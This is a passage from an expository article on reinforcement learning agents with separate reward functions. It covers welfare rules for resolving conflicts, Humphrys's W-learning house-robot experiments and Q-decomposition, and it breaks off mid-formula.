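# Learning agents with separate reward functions: how their objectives conflict and how the conflicts are resolved

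## What a separate reward function is and when objectives conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Most research gives one agent one reward function, but since the 1990s researchers have also built systems in which several learners, each with its own reward function, share an environment or even a single robot body. One learner's progress can then reduce another's reward, so the designer needs a rule for resolving the conflict. People who train a single language model for groups with different preferences face much the same problem.

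### Rewards, returns and Q-values

The standard model of a single learner's problem is the Markov decision process. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set it out as a list of parts: the states the environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, the probabilities of the starting states, and a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1. The agent's task is to maximise its expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

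$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a given policy.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that moves up or down a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit brings a reward of 1, every other move brings 0, and all Q-values start at zero. On the first run the agent wanders until it leaves at the bottom, and it records a value of 1 for "down" in the bottom cell. On the next run it moves from the middle cell to the bottom cell, and the value of "down" in the middle cell rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One run later, the value of "down" in the top cell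 reaches 0.81. From then on the agent can find the rewarding exit from any cell by taking the action with the largest Q-value.

The rule behind these numbers is Q-learning. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and landing in state *s′*, the agent makes this correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The step size η (1 in the corridor) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Sarsa, a close relative, takes its name from the sequence *s, a, r, s′, a′* and differs in one term:

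$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead uses the value of the learner's own best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Suppose the corridor agent has finished learning, steps down into the bottom cell and then goes back up to explore. Q-learning still values the step down at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sarsa uses the value of the upward move, 0.81, and values the step down at 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73.

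Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently in a textbook test where an agent walks along a cliff and makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa accounts for the random moves, so it learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training. For small problems, Q-learning's values are guaranteed to converge to the optimal ones from any source of experience, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Sarsa's guarantee also requires the random exploration to fade away.

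The assumption about the next action matters even more when a learner shares a body with others, because another learner may choose that action. Q-learning's estimate of a state's value then includes rewards that the learner may never receive.

Some learners use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises the return, instead of keeping Q-values. The discussion of conflict below applies equally to them.

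### Who acts, and for whom

Several learners can control one body. In a self-driving car, for example, one learner might be rewarded for saving time and another for saving fuel. Researchers call such learners subagents, modules or advisors. The car can take only one road at a fork, so a component called the arbitrator has to turn the learners' proposals into a single action.

Agents with bodies of their own need no arbitrator, since each of them simply acts and the environment responds to the combination. The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, probabilities for the next state that depend on everyone's actions together, a discount factor, and a separate reward function for each agent. In a partially observable version, each agent sees an observation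 in place of the full state. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) writes agent *i*'s return as

$$R_i(\vec{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(\vec{a}_t, s_t)\Big]$$

where the arrows mark lists with one entry per agent. The return of agent *i* depends on the whole list of policies, so it has no best policy until the others' policies are known, and those are changing too while everybody learns. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone, though a game can have several of these.

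A single agent can also act for several principals, the people or groups on whose behalf it works. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers individuals, companies or states that build or buy one system together. Such a system has no competing agents, but the principals have to decide beforehand how much it will favour each of them. Principals can also have separate agents. If two companies each train a negotiating system and the two systems then negotiate with each other, the result is again a Markov game.

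A team whose members all receive the same reward fits none of these arrangements, even though it has several learners. Suppose two kitchen robots both get one point for every dish either of them serves. Any plan that is better for one robot is better for the other, so their objectives never conflict. They may still bump into each other and have trouble telling whose action earned the point.

### Conflict and Pareto efficiency

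Objectives conflict when no available action (or, for agents with separate bodies, no joint plan) is best for every agent. Agents with different reward functions may still prefer the same action. For example, if one learner in a car is rewarded for arriving quickly and another for saving fuel, they agree when the quickest road also burns the least fuel. Even when objectives conflict, in most of the interesting cases some agreement would leave every agent better off than no agreement, so one agent's gain is not always another's loss.

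With a single reward, any two policies can be ranked by their expected return from a given state, though they may tie. With several rewards, each policy has a list of expected returns, one for each reward. Roijers and colleagues point out that these lists are only partially ordered, since one policy may take less time but use more fuel than another. Choosing between such policies requires information that the separate rewards do not contain.

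Some options can be ruled out without any such information. For example, the car might have four possible routes. The time learner's payoff is the number of minutes the car arrives early, and the fuel learner's payoff is the number of litres left in the tank. If the learners don't agree on a route, the car stays parked and both get zero.

- Route A gives the time learner 12 and the fuel learner 1, or (12, 1) for short.
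- Route B gives (7, 3).
- Route C gives (4, 4).
- Route D gives (6, 2).

Route D is worse than B for both learners, so there is no reason to take it. A, B and C are Pareto-efficient, meaning that moving from any of them to another option makes at least one learner worse off. Critch and Russell apply the same test to whole policies, calculating each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs about the world.

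Pareto efficiency rules out route D but does not determine which of the remaining routes to take. The efficient set includes both the time learner's best route, A, and the fuel learner's best route, C.

### Sum, minimum and Nash product

Three rules for choosing among efficient outcomes are common. The utilitarian rule selects the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. The egalitarian rule selects the one where the worst-off agent's payoff is largest. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) connects this rule with John Rawls's theory of justice. The Nash rule selects the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over their no-agreement payoffs.

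The three rules select different options in the car example. The sums are 13 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, so the sum rule selects A. The smaller payoffs are 1, 3 and 4, so the minimum rule selects C. The products are 12, 21 and 16, so the Nash rule selects B.

The rules are less unrelated than they look. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places them in one family, the generalised means

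$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $u_i$ is agent *i*'s payoff. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The lower the *p*, the more a bad result for one agent drags the score down.

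Ordinary Q-learning can maximise the sum of two agents' returns, because adding their rewards at each step and then totalling the results gives the same number. The product of their returns can't be calculated step by step in this way. Suppose one agent earns 1 today and nothing tomorrow, and another earns nothing today and 1 tomorrow. The product of their undiscounted totals is 1, but the product of their rewards is 0 on each day. Roijers and colleagues warn that under nonlinear rules like this, the best policy may have to use chance or depend on past events, and standard methods may no longer apply.

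Agents can also fail because each follows a different rule for choosing an outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach the payoffs are (4, 1), if both choose Stravinsky they are (2, 2), and if they choose differently both get nothing. Bach has the higher sum of payoffs, and Stravinsky has the higher minimum. A coin toss that both players can see has the highest Nash product, because its expected payoffs of (3, 1.5) multiply to 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. Each choice is defensible, but if one designer trains its player to maximise the sum and the other trains its player to maximise the minimum, the players go to different concerts and both get nothing.

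### Rewards in different units

The arithmetic so far has treated a minute and a litre as equal. If the engineer records the fuel in decilitres instead, every number the fuel learner receives becomes ten times larger, and so do all its Q-values. Their order doesn't change, so the learner prefers the same routes as before.

| Route | Payoffs, litres | Sum | Minimum | Product | Payoffs, decilitres | Sum | Minimum | Product |
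|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 | 12, 10 | 22 | **10** | 120 |
| B | 7, 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** | 7, 30 | 37 | 7 | **210** |
| C | 4, 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 | 4, 40 | **44** | 4 | 160 |

The sum now selects C and the minimum selects A, so the two rules have swapped routes. The Nash product still selects B, because the change multiplies every route's product by ten.

The sum and the minimum make sense only if one agent's unit of reward means the same as another's, which is the problem of comparable rewards. Changing an agent's unit changes its weight in the sum. If the fuel learner's payoffs are multiplied by *k*, A has the highest sum for *k* below 2.5, B for *k* between 2.5 and 3, and C for *k* above 3. Critch and Russell prove that, if the agent can choose randomly between policies at the start, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted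 sum of the principals' expected utilities. With suitable weights, maximising the sum can therefore produce any efficient compromise, but the weights may only reflect the units in which the rewards happened to be measured.

An agent's choices do not reveal the right unit for its utility. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) starts from the standard theory of choice under risk, in which an agent's preferences, even between lotteries, fix its utilities only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Equilibria do not depend on the multiplier or the constant, but measures based on the sum of utilities do. One such measure is the price of anarchy, which is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the paper's two-player example, the price of anarchy is 3/2 when welfare is the sum of utilities.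 Tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium but raises the ratio to 13/8. When welfare is the Nash product instead, the ratio is 9/4 both before and after the tripling.

Even judgements that look safe can depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. Stastny and colleagues compare two efficient outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11), and call (1, 11) unreasonable because no impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would rank it higher. Their judgement is sensible only if both players' payoffs share a unit. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by 15, the outcomes become (15, 150) and (1, 165). Adding the payoffs, which is an impartial rule, now ranks the second outcome higher, by 166 to 165.

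The Nash product's own weakness is that its result depends on where each party's zero is set. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) states that, within the family of generalised means, only the Nash rule is independent of each party's scale and only the sum is independent of each party's zero. If the fuel learner gets a bonus of 10 litres in every case, including when the car stays parked, the raw payoffs become (12, 11), (7, 13) and (4, 14). Their products are 132, 91 and 56, so the rule picks A. Subtracting the fuel learner's new no-agreement payoff of 10 makes it pick B again. The Nash rule therefore works only if the parties agree on what happens without an agreement, which they may dispute.

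The Nash rule also doesn't settle how much each party should count. Shilov and colleagues show that when neither units nor zeros are comparable between agents, a few mild axioms lead to a rule that multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline, where each gain may have its own exponent. The exponents have to be equal only if the rule is also required to treat the agents alike. For instance, cubing the time learner's gain makes the product 1,728 for A, 1,029 for B and 256 for C, and A wins whether the units are litres or decilitres.

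Sometimes objectives share a common unit. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can price the commuters' lost working hours, and pollution credits have a market price, so the planner can express both objectives in money and add them. Combining several objectives into one number is called scalarisation. However, the price of the credits changes daily, and a new railway line might spoil a view that nobody has priced. A planner could estimate that loss from falling house prices, but people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. When several learners share one body and their objectives have no common unit, an impossibility theorem rules out any arbitrator that meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

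## A house robot run by competing learners: W-learning

An arbitrator's task is much easier if the designer is allowed to decide how much each learner's reward counts. Mark Humphrys made that assumption in the mid-1990s, as a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. In his method, W-learning, the robot takes the action preferred by the learner that stands to lose most in the current state if the robot does something else. Humphrys tested W-learning and several rival methods in a simulated house.

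Humphrys got the idea of several agents inhabiting one body from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Rodney Brooks built robots in layers, each with its own link from sensing to action, so that the lower layers still work without the higher ones. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) points out that in Brooks's robots, the programmer decides when one layer takes over from another. Humphrys wanted the learners to decide this by competing.

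### The house and its eight learners

*The House Robot problem*, a chapter of Humphrys's thesis, describes a house that is a grid of 15 by 15 squares with three entrances and two inner walls. The layout changes every 700 steps. People cross the house at random and drop dirt as they go. The robot has to come close to a person to tell whether they are a stranger or a family member. It should then follow strangers and keep out of the family's way. It should also pick up dirt, return to its plug to recharge and empty its bag, and put out fires by moving onto the burning squares.

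At each step the robot moves in one of eight directions or stays still. It has no memory, and it senses the direction, but not the distance, of the plug and of the nearest dirt, wall, person and smoke. The sensor readings can form 1.2 million states, so with nine actions a full table of Q-values would have 10.8 million entries. Humphrys wanted a world where several goals stay active at once and a fixed order of priority works badly, rather than a realistic house.

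In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) used a global score to compare methods on one scale. The robot gains 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the family's way, 0.1 for every step with an unseen stranger in the house, and 0.1 for every step with a fire burning, plus a further 0.5 if the fire is large. An earlier version gave a full point for reaching the plug, which made jumping in and out of the plug without stopping the best behaviour.

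The learners themselves never see the global score. Each has a reward of its own and senses only what that reward depends on.

| Learner | Senses | Gets its reward when |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | direction of dirt, state of the bag | the robot picks up dirt |
| Plug | direction of the plug | the robot arrives at the plug |
| Fire | direction of smoke, whether a wall is in between | the robot puts out a fire |
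| Stranger | direction and identity of a person | a known stranger is in view |
| Family | direction and identity of a person | no family member is in the way |
| Identification | direction and identity of a person | the robot identifies someone |
| Open space | direction of a wall | the robot loses sight of a wall |
| Wall | direction of a wall | the wall stays in the same direction |

Each reward is a fixed number when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The size of that number affects how strongly a learner competes, but not which action it proposes.

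The eight learners first acquire their Q-values over 300,000 steps. At each step, the robot takes the action proposed by one learner, chosen at random, and all eight learn from the result.

### How the learners compete

The 1995 report has a simpler example, a foraging robot with a food learner and a hiding learner. While the robot carries nothing, the food learner gives a weight of 10 to its proposal to go to the food, and the hiding learner gives a weight of 9 to its proposal to go to the nest, so the robot goes to the food. Once it is carrying food, the food learner's weight drops to 5 while the hiding learner's stays at 9, so the robot returns to the nest. The robot forages even though neither learner has any information about the other.

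In that example the weights are simply given. W-learning is a way for the learners to find them by experience:

1. The robot observes state *s*. Each learner *i* proposes the action $a_i$ with its highest Q-value and attaches its current weight for that state, $W_i(s)$.
2. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest weight.
3. Each learner receives its own reward $r_i$ and observes the next state *s′*.
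4. Each losing learner moves its weight towards the loss it has just incurred.
5. The winner's weight stays as it was.

With step size η, the correction for a losing learner is

$$W_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,W_i(s) + \eta\,\Big[\,Q_i(s,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the return the learner predicted for its own proposal. The term in round brackets is the reward it received after the winner's action, plus the discounted value of the robot's next state. In ordinary Q-learning, the average gap between prediction and outcome closes as the predictions improve. Here the average gap stays positive if the winner's action is worse for the losing learner than its own proposal, and it is zero if the two are equally good.

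A losing learner needs only its own reward and the next state, not the action the winner proposed, so W-learning can also combine learners that have different sensors or different sets of actions.

The robot did what the winner proposed, so the winner's expected loss is zero and its weight stays fixed. If the winner also updated its weight, the weight would shrink until another learner overtook it, then the new winner's weight would shrink, and the lead would keep changing. With the winner's weight fixed, the lead changes only when a losing learner's weight rises above it, and eventually one learner holds a weight that the others cannot reach. The drawback is that nothing corrects a winner whose weight is too high by accident, so Humphrys starts all weights at zero or at random negative values.

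### Highest Q-value or greatest loss

A simpler arbitrator would skip the weights and obey the learner with the highest Q-value. Humphrys compares the two rules with two learners and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First learner's Q-value | **1.1** | 1 |
| Second learner's Q-value | 0 | **0.9** |

The first learner proposes action 1 and the second proposes action 2. Under the highest-Q rule, the first learner wins because 1.1 is more than 0.9. It gets 1.1 and the second learner gets nothing. The greatest-loss rule compares what each learner would lose if the other's action were taken, which is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The second learner wins, so the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.9. The total is 1.9, compared with 1.1 under the highest-Q rule.

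W-learning reaches this result in a few steps. Suppose both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.5 and the robot happens to obey the first learner. The second learner predicted 0.9 and got 0, so its weight rises to 0.45 and the robot obeys it from then on. The first learner's weight then climbs towards 0.1, so it stays below 0.45.

Making the second learner's rewards larger does not fix the highest-Q rule. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1997), the thesis that followed the paper of the same title, shows this by adding a state in which the roles are reversed, so that the first learner's Q-values are (0, 0.9) and the second's are (1.1, 1). Action 2 is again the better compromise. Suppose the second learner's rewards are multiplied by *k*. To win the original state, it needs 0.9*k* to be above 1.1, so *k* must be more than 1.22. To give way in the new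 state, it needs 1.1*k* to be below 0.9, so *k* must be less than 0.82. No value of *k* meets both conditions. The greatest-loss rule picks action 2 in both states for any *k* between 1/9 and 9.

The greatest-loss rule therefore tolerates considerable error in the reward sizes, but it still depends on them. At *k* = 10, the second learner wins both states. The rule is useless for learners whose rewards have no common scale.

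### Negotiated W-learning

If all the learners choose from the same set of actions, each already has a Q-value for every proposal the others might make. It can then calculate its loss directly. Negotiated W-learning uses this to settle the contest afresh at every step:

1. Pick a learner at random as leader *k*, and set its weight $W_k$ to zero.
2. Let every other learner *i* calculate its loss under the leader's proposal, $W_i = Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a_k)$.
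3. If the largest of these losses is greater than $W_k$, make that learner the new leader, let it keep its loss as its weight, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise carry out the leader's action.

Each new leader has a higher weight than the one before, so the loop must end. With *n* learners it takes at most *n* + 1 rounds, which is nine for the house robot. In a run of about 40,000 steps, contests averaged 2.3 rounds, 98% took two or three, and none took more than five. Despite its name, the method involves no learning beyond the Q-values, because the robot discards the weights after each step.

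### Four rules for choosing an action

Humphrys calls a learner's Q-value for an action its happiness. Its unhappiness is the amount by which this falls short of its best Q-value. An arbitrator can look at happiness or unhappiness, and at one learner or at all of them together, which gives four rules:

| Rule | Action chosen |
|---|---|
| Best happiness | $\max_a \max_i Q_i(s,a)$ |
| Worst unhappiness | $\min_a \max_i \,[Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a)]$ |
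| Collective happiness | $\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$ |
| Collective unhappiness | $\min_a \sum_i \,[Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a)]$ |

The best-happiness rule is the same as the highest-Q rule. W-learning and its negotiated version both approximate the worst-unhappiness rule. The collective-happiness rule takes the utilitarian approach of summing the agents' Q-values, which later became a learning architecture of its own.

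When the learners have the same set of actions, the two collective rules always choose the same action, because the sum of the learners' best Q-values is the same whatever the robot does. The rules differ when each learner has its own set of actions. A learner then has no Q-value for another's proposal, so the arbitrator can't add up happiness in advance, but it can still let the robot try a proposal and record the other learners' losses.

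Worst unhappiness resembles the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest payoff, but it uses losses instead of payoffs. Humphrys saw a problem with the egalitarian rule. If one learner's Q-values never rise above 0.02 and everyone else's are above 1, that learner always has the smallest payoff, so it would decide every action even though it has almost nothing to gain.

Another of his examples shows how the rules diverge, and also exposes a weakness in the negotiated version:

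| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | **1** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Learner 2 | 0 | **1** | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Learner 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Learner 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1** |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.48 |

Worst unhappiness selects action 3 and the collective rules select action 4. The result of negotiated W-learning depends on which learner leads first. If learner 4 leads, learner 3 would lose 0.5 and takes over. No learner loses more than 0.3 under action 3, so the contest ends. If learner 1 leads, learner 2 would lose 1 and takes over. Learner 1 now loses 1, but that is not more than the leader's weight, so the robot carries out action 2 and the largest individual loss is as high as it can be. For learners that share their actions, Humphrys recommends in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*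 that the arbitrator skip negotiation and calculate the worst-unhappiness action directly. He expected this to beat negotiated W-learning but did not test it.

Humphrys objects that collective rules let a majority with little at stake outweigh one learner with a great deal at stake. He imagines seven learners. Action 1 is worth 10 to the first learner and 3 to each of the others, while action 2 is worth 0 to the first and 5 to each of the others. The sums are 28 and 30, so a collective rule chooses action 2. Under worst unhappiness, the first learner's potential loss of 10 is larger than any other learner's potential loss of 2, so the robot chooses action 1. Humphrys takes the large gap between the first learner's two values as a sign that it can't recover from a mistake here. If the robot could soon return to this state, action 2 would still have a fairly high Q-value for that learner. A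 robot that follows the majority may therefore lose the first learner's contribution permanently.

Humphrys also gives an example of the opposite case. Under one action, three of four learners get at least 0.99 and the fourth gets 0 when it could have had 1. Under another action, the fourth gets 1 and the other three get nothing. The largest loss is 1 either way, so worst unhappiness ranks the two actions as equal, although the second leaves three learners with nothing instead of one. Humphrys answers that a critical state for one learner will usually be an ordinary state for the rest. This assumption may be true of many environments, but only an experiment could show whether it holds in his house.

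### Scores and memory

Humphrys tested each method over 20,000 steps. The last column of the table shows how many numbers each method would have to store if it used full tables.

| Method | Points per 100 steps | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner on the global score | 6.285 | 10,800,000 |
| Hand-coded program | 8.612 | – |
| W-learning, small state spaces | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 | 9,601,440 |
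| W-learning, full state space | 14.871 | 9,601,440 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |
| Collective happiness | no test | 1,440 |
| Collective unhappiness | no test | 1,600 |

The hand-coded program follows strict priorities. It attends to people only when there is no fire, and to dirt only when there is neither fire nor a person. Its low score suggests that the robot does better when it interleaves its goals.

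In hierarchical Q-learning, a design by Long-Ji Lin, the learners propose actions as before, but another Q-learner arbitrates between them. It learns from the global score which learner's proposal to follow in each state. This is easier than learning which action to take, because the proposals are already sensible.

The methods need different amounts of memory because they use different amounts of the state. The eight learners' small state spaces have 160 states in total, so with nine actions they need 1,440 Q-values. W-learning adds one weight per state. If the weights are indexed by the full state, each of the eight learners needs 1.2 million of them. Humphrys used neural networks in place of the largest tables, and the hierarchical system he ran had only five learners.

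Weights for the small state spaces are crude because the fire learner has a single weight for "smoke in direction 5", whether the dirt learner's proposal leads towards the smoke or away from it. Full-state weights avoid this problem, but a neural network can't keep the winner's weight unchanged, because training it on one state also changes its output for others. Humphrys had the robot obey random winners for 30,000 steps and then trained the networks on the recorded losses. Each learner's weight is therefore its average loss under all the others, rather than its loss under the actual winner. He thought a better training schedule would have raised the score.

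The thesis attributes the highest-Q rule's strong result, which is surprising after the two-action example, to the kind of conflict in the house. Every action is a movement, and two movements that are almost equally good for one learner usually go in similar directions, so they are almost equally good for the other learner too. In the example, this would change the 0 to something like 0.8. Both actions would then have a total of 1.9, and it would hardly matter which learner wins.

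### How far the scores support selfish learners

Humphrys concludes in the 1996 paper that "selfishness on the part of agents is justified". He argues that competition is more likely to maximise the learners' combined rewards because competing learners pick up rewards that a single global function misses, but his experiment supports a narrower claim.

Each learner's strength depends on the size of its reward. These sizes were chosen by a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidates and breeds the next generation from the best. For each of the four W methods (the two forms of W-learning, the highest-Q rule and the negotiated version), a separate search looked for the eight reward sizes with the highest global score. Each search had 60 candidates and ran for 30 generations, and the table gives the scores of the best combinations found. These combinations differ a lot between methods.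 For example, the highest-Q rule has a reward of 1.00 for the fire learner and 0.08 for the family learner, while negotiated W-learning has 0.34 for the fire learner and 0.74 for the family learner.

Humphrys did not run a comparable search for the single Q-learner or the hierarchical system. He adjusted their networks and input coding and reported the best score he got. In the thesis he asks whether the comparison is unfair, and answers that the W methods can run without a global score and that he searched against one only to put all the methods on the same scale. Without one, a designer could watch the robot and increase the reward of any learner that had too little influence.

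This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way of building robots, but it doesn't correct the comparison. Each W method had up to 1,800 attempts at the global score, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Some of the gap between 13.641 and 18.212 may come from the search. Comparisons among the four W methods are safer, since all four had the same search.

The search also means that the learners are selfish only in a limited sense. No learner has access to the global score, but the search uses that score to set the reward sizes, which determine how much influence each learner has. The designer's trade-offs between fire, dirt and strangers therefore still shape the system.

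A more serious gap is that Humphrys never ran the collective rules. The experiment compares competing learners with systems that learn from a global reward, so it doesn't show whether selfish arbitration beats cooperative arbitration. Humphrys repeats in the thesis that the collective methods are untested, and its appendix of experiments contains none of them.

Humphrys acknowledges that a single Q-learner with a full table, unlimited experience and a true Markov decision process would be unbeatable, so the scores don't show that global rewards are a bad guide in principle. The house met none of these conditions. He suspects that the neural networks lost the small and rare rewards because training on the large and frequent ones also changed the values of other states. If he is right, splitting the task among learners helps because each part is easier to learn.

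There is also no clear winner among the W methods. Negotiated W-learning came first, but the highest-Q rule, which ignores losses, came second. Humphrys calls the experiments inconclusive and proposes a harder world, where small detours bring larger rewards. He notes in *Summary*, another thesis chapter, that a fully decentralised system, whose learners share neither sensors nor actions, has to use either the highest-Q rule or W-learning with small state spaces, which was the weakest of the four W methods in the house.

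### Many bodies and deep networks

Ivana Dusparic and Vinny Cahill of Trinity College Dublin extended W-learning to systems of many agents that share an environment. These agents may have different objectives, and what one does for its own objectives can affect how well another meets its own (*Distributed W-Learning*, Dusparic and Cahill, 2010). Under distributed W-learning, the agents learn these dependencies and use them to cooperate. *Using Distributed W-Learning for Multi-Policy Optimization in Decentralized Autonomic Systems* (Dusparic and Cahill, 2009) reports an initial evaluation in which collaborating agents with several objectives outperformed both agents that did not collaborate and systems that pursued a single objective. The comparison between collaborating and non-collaborating agents is close to the one missing from the house-robot experiment, though it concerns a different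 kind of system.

Deep W-networks extend W-learning to larger neural networks. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies them to a system that repeatedly selects its own configuration to keep both average response time and configuration cost low. Each objective has one network for its Q-values and another for its weights, and the system carries out the proposal with the highest weight. The Q-networks and W-networks train on separate stores of past experience. Training updates the Q-networks first and the W-networks only after a delay, which keeps the learning stable. A weight measures the gap between a prediction and an outcome, so it means little while the predictions are still poor.

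A weight grows in proportion to the reward it is based on, so the designer still has to put response time and cost on a common scale first.

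## Adding up the learners' values: from Q-decomposition to Ms. Pac-Man

Humphrys described a rule that takes the action with the largest sum of Q-values, but he never ran it. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complete design around that rule. At every step, each subagent reports a Q-value for each possible action, and an arbitrator takes the action with the largest total. Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard published an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa, in the same year.

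Because the learners report all their values, the arbitrator can find compromises that none of them would have proposed. Suppose one learner in a car values three roads at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. If each learner recommended only its favourite road, the arbitrator would have to choose between the first and the third, and one learner would get a road it values at 0. With all the values, the arbitrator can add them to get 10, 18 and 10, so it takes the second road.

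Designers who use this method usually start from one overall reward and split it into parts that add up to the whole. The parts therefore share a unit, and designers can judge the arbitrator against the policy that a perfect single learner would find for the total reward.

### Why the subagents' learning rule matters

The sum leads to that policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa. After each step, subagent *j* moves its value $Q_j(s,a)$ towards $r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',a')$. The subagents share a body, so the next action *a′* is the same for all of them, and their targets add up to

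$$\sum_j \big[r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',a')\big] = r + \gamma\, Q_\Sigma(s',a')$$

where *r* is the total reward and $Q_\Sigma$ is the sum of the subagents' Q-values. A single Sarsa learner trained on the total reward would have exactly this target. If the subagents use tables and the same step size, their summed values therefore change just as that learner's values would, and the policy becomes optimal as the random exploration fades away.

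Q-learning subagents instead use their own best next actions, which may differ. The sum of their targets contains a sum of maxima where a single Q-learner would have the maximum of a sum, and

$$\sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

The sum of the subagents' maximum values is never less than the highest total value of any one action, because no action can be worth more to a subagent than its own best action. The two are equal only if some action is best for every subagent, so summing the maxima overestimates the total wherever the objectives conflict. For example, if one subagent values two actions at 1 and 0 and another values them at 0 and 1, the maxima sum to 2, but each action has a total of only 1. Russell and Zimdars report that local Q-learning makes the whole system behave suboptimally.

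The guarantee for Sarsa requires each subagent to see the full state, even though much of the point of splitting a task is to give each learner a small part of it. The arbitrator's next action depends on every subagent's values, so it depends on everything that any of them senses. A fruit learner that senses only its own fruit can't tell whether a ghost is about to send the robot the other way. Russell and Zimdars do find that much smaller state and action spaces are enough in some cases, but their analysis doesn't cover learners trained on partial states, according to *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017). The same paper says Sprague and Ballard overlooked that such learners cannot accurately estimate the policy the robot is following.

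### A system that waits for ever

The overestimate can stop a system from doing anything. Laroche and colleagues, then at Microsoft's Maluuba laboratory in Montreal, show this in an example with two goals and two subagents, which they call advisors. The system can pursue the first advisor's goal or the second's, or stay where it is. Reaching either goal ends the run.

Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to either goal is worth 1 to one advisor and 0 to the other, so the values sum to 1. Each advisor's value for waiting is 0.9, because it is calculated as if the system will go to that advisor's goal on the next step. These values sum to 1.8, which is more than 1, so the system waits. It then faces the same choice at every later step, so it never goes to either goal.

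Random tie-breaking doesn't help here, because the system assigns a higher value to waiting than to pursuing either goal. This differs from the paradox of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey starves between two equally good options and a coin toss would save it. For goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, the system waits whenever γ is greater than both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. The threshold is 0.5 when the goals are equal and 0.75 when one is worth three times as much as the other.

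With Sarsa learners, the system would eventually stop waiting. If the learners start with the faulty values, use a step size of 1 and learn while the system waits, each wait multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9, because it brings no reward and leads to another wait. After six waits, the sum has fallen from 1.8 to 0.96. This is below 1, so the system goes to a goal.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Formally, it is a state where the best available sum is smaller than γ times the sum of the advisors' separate maxima:

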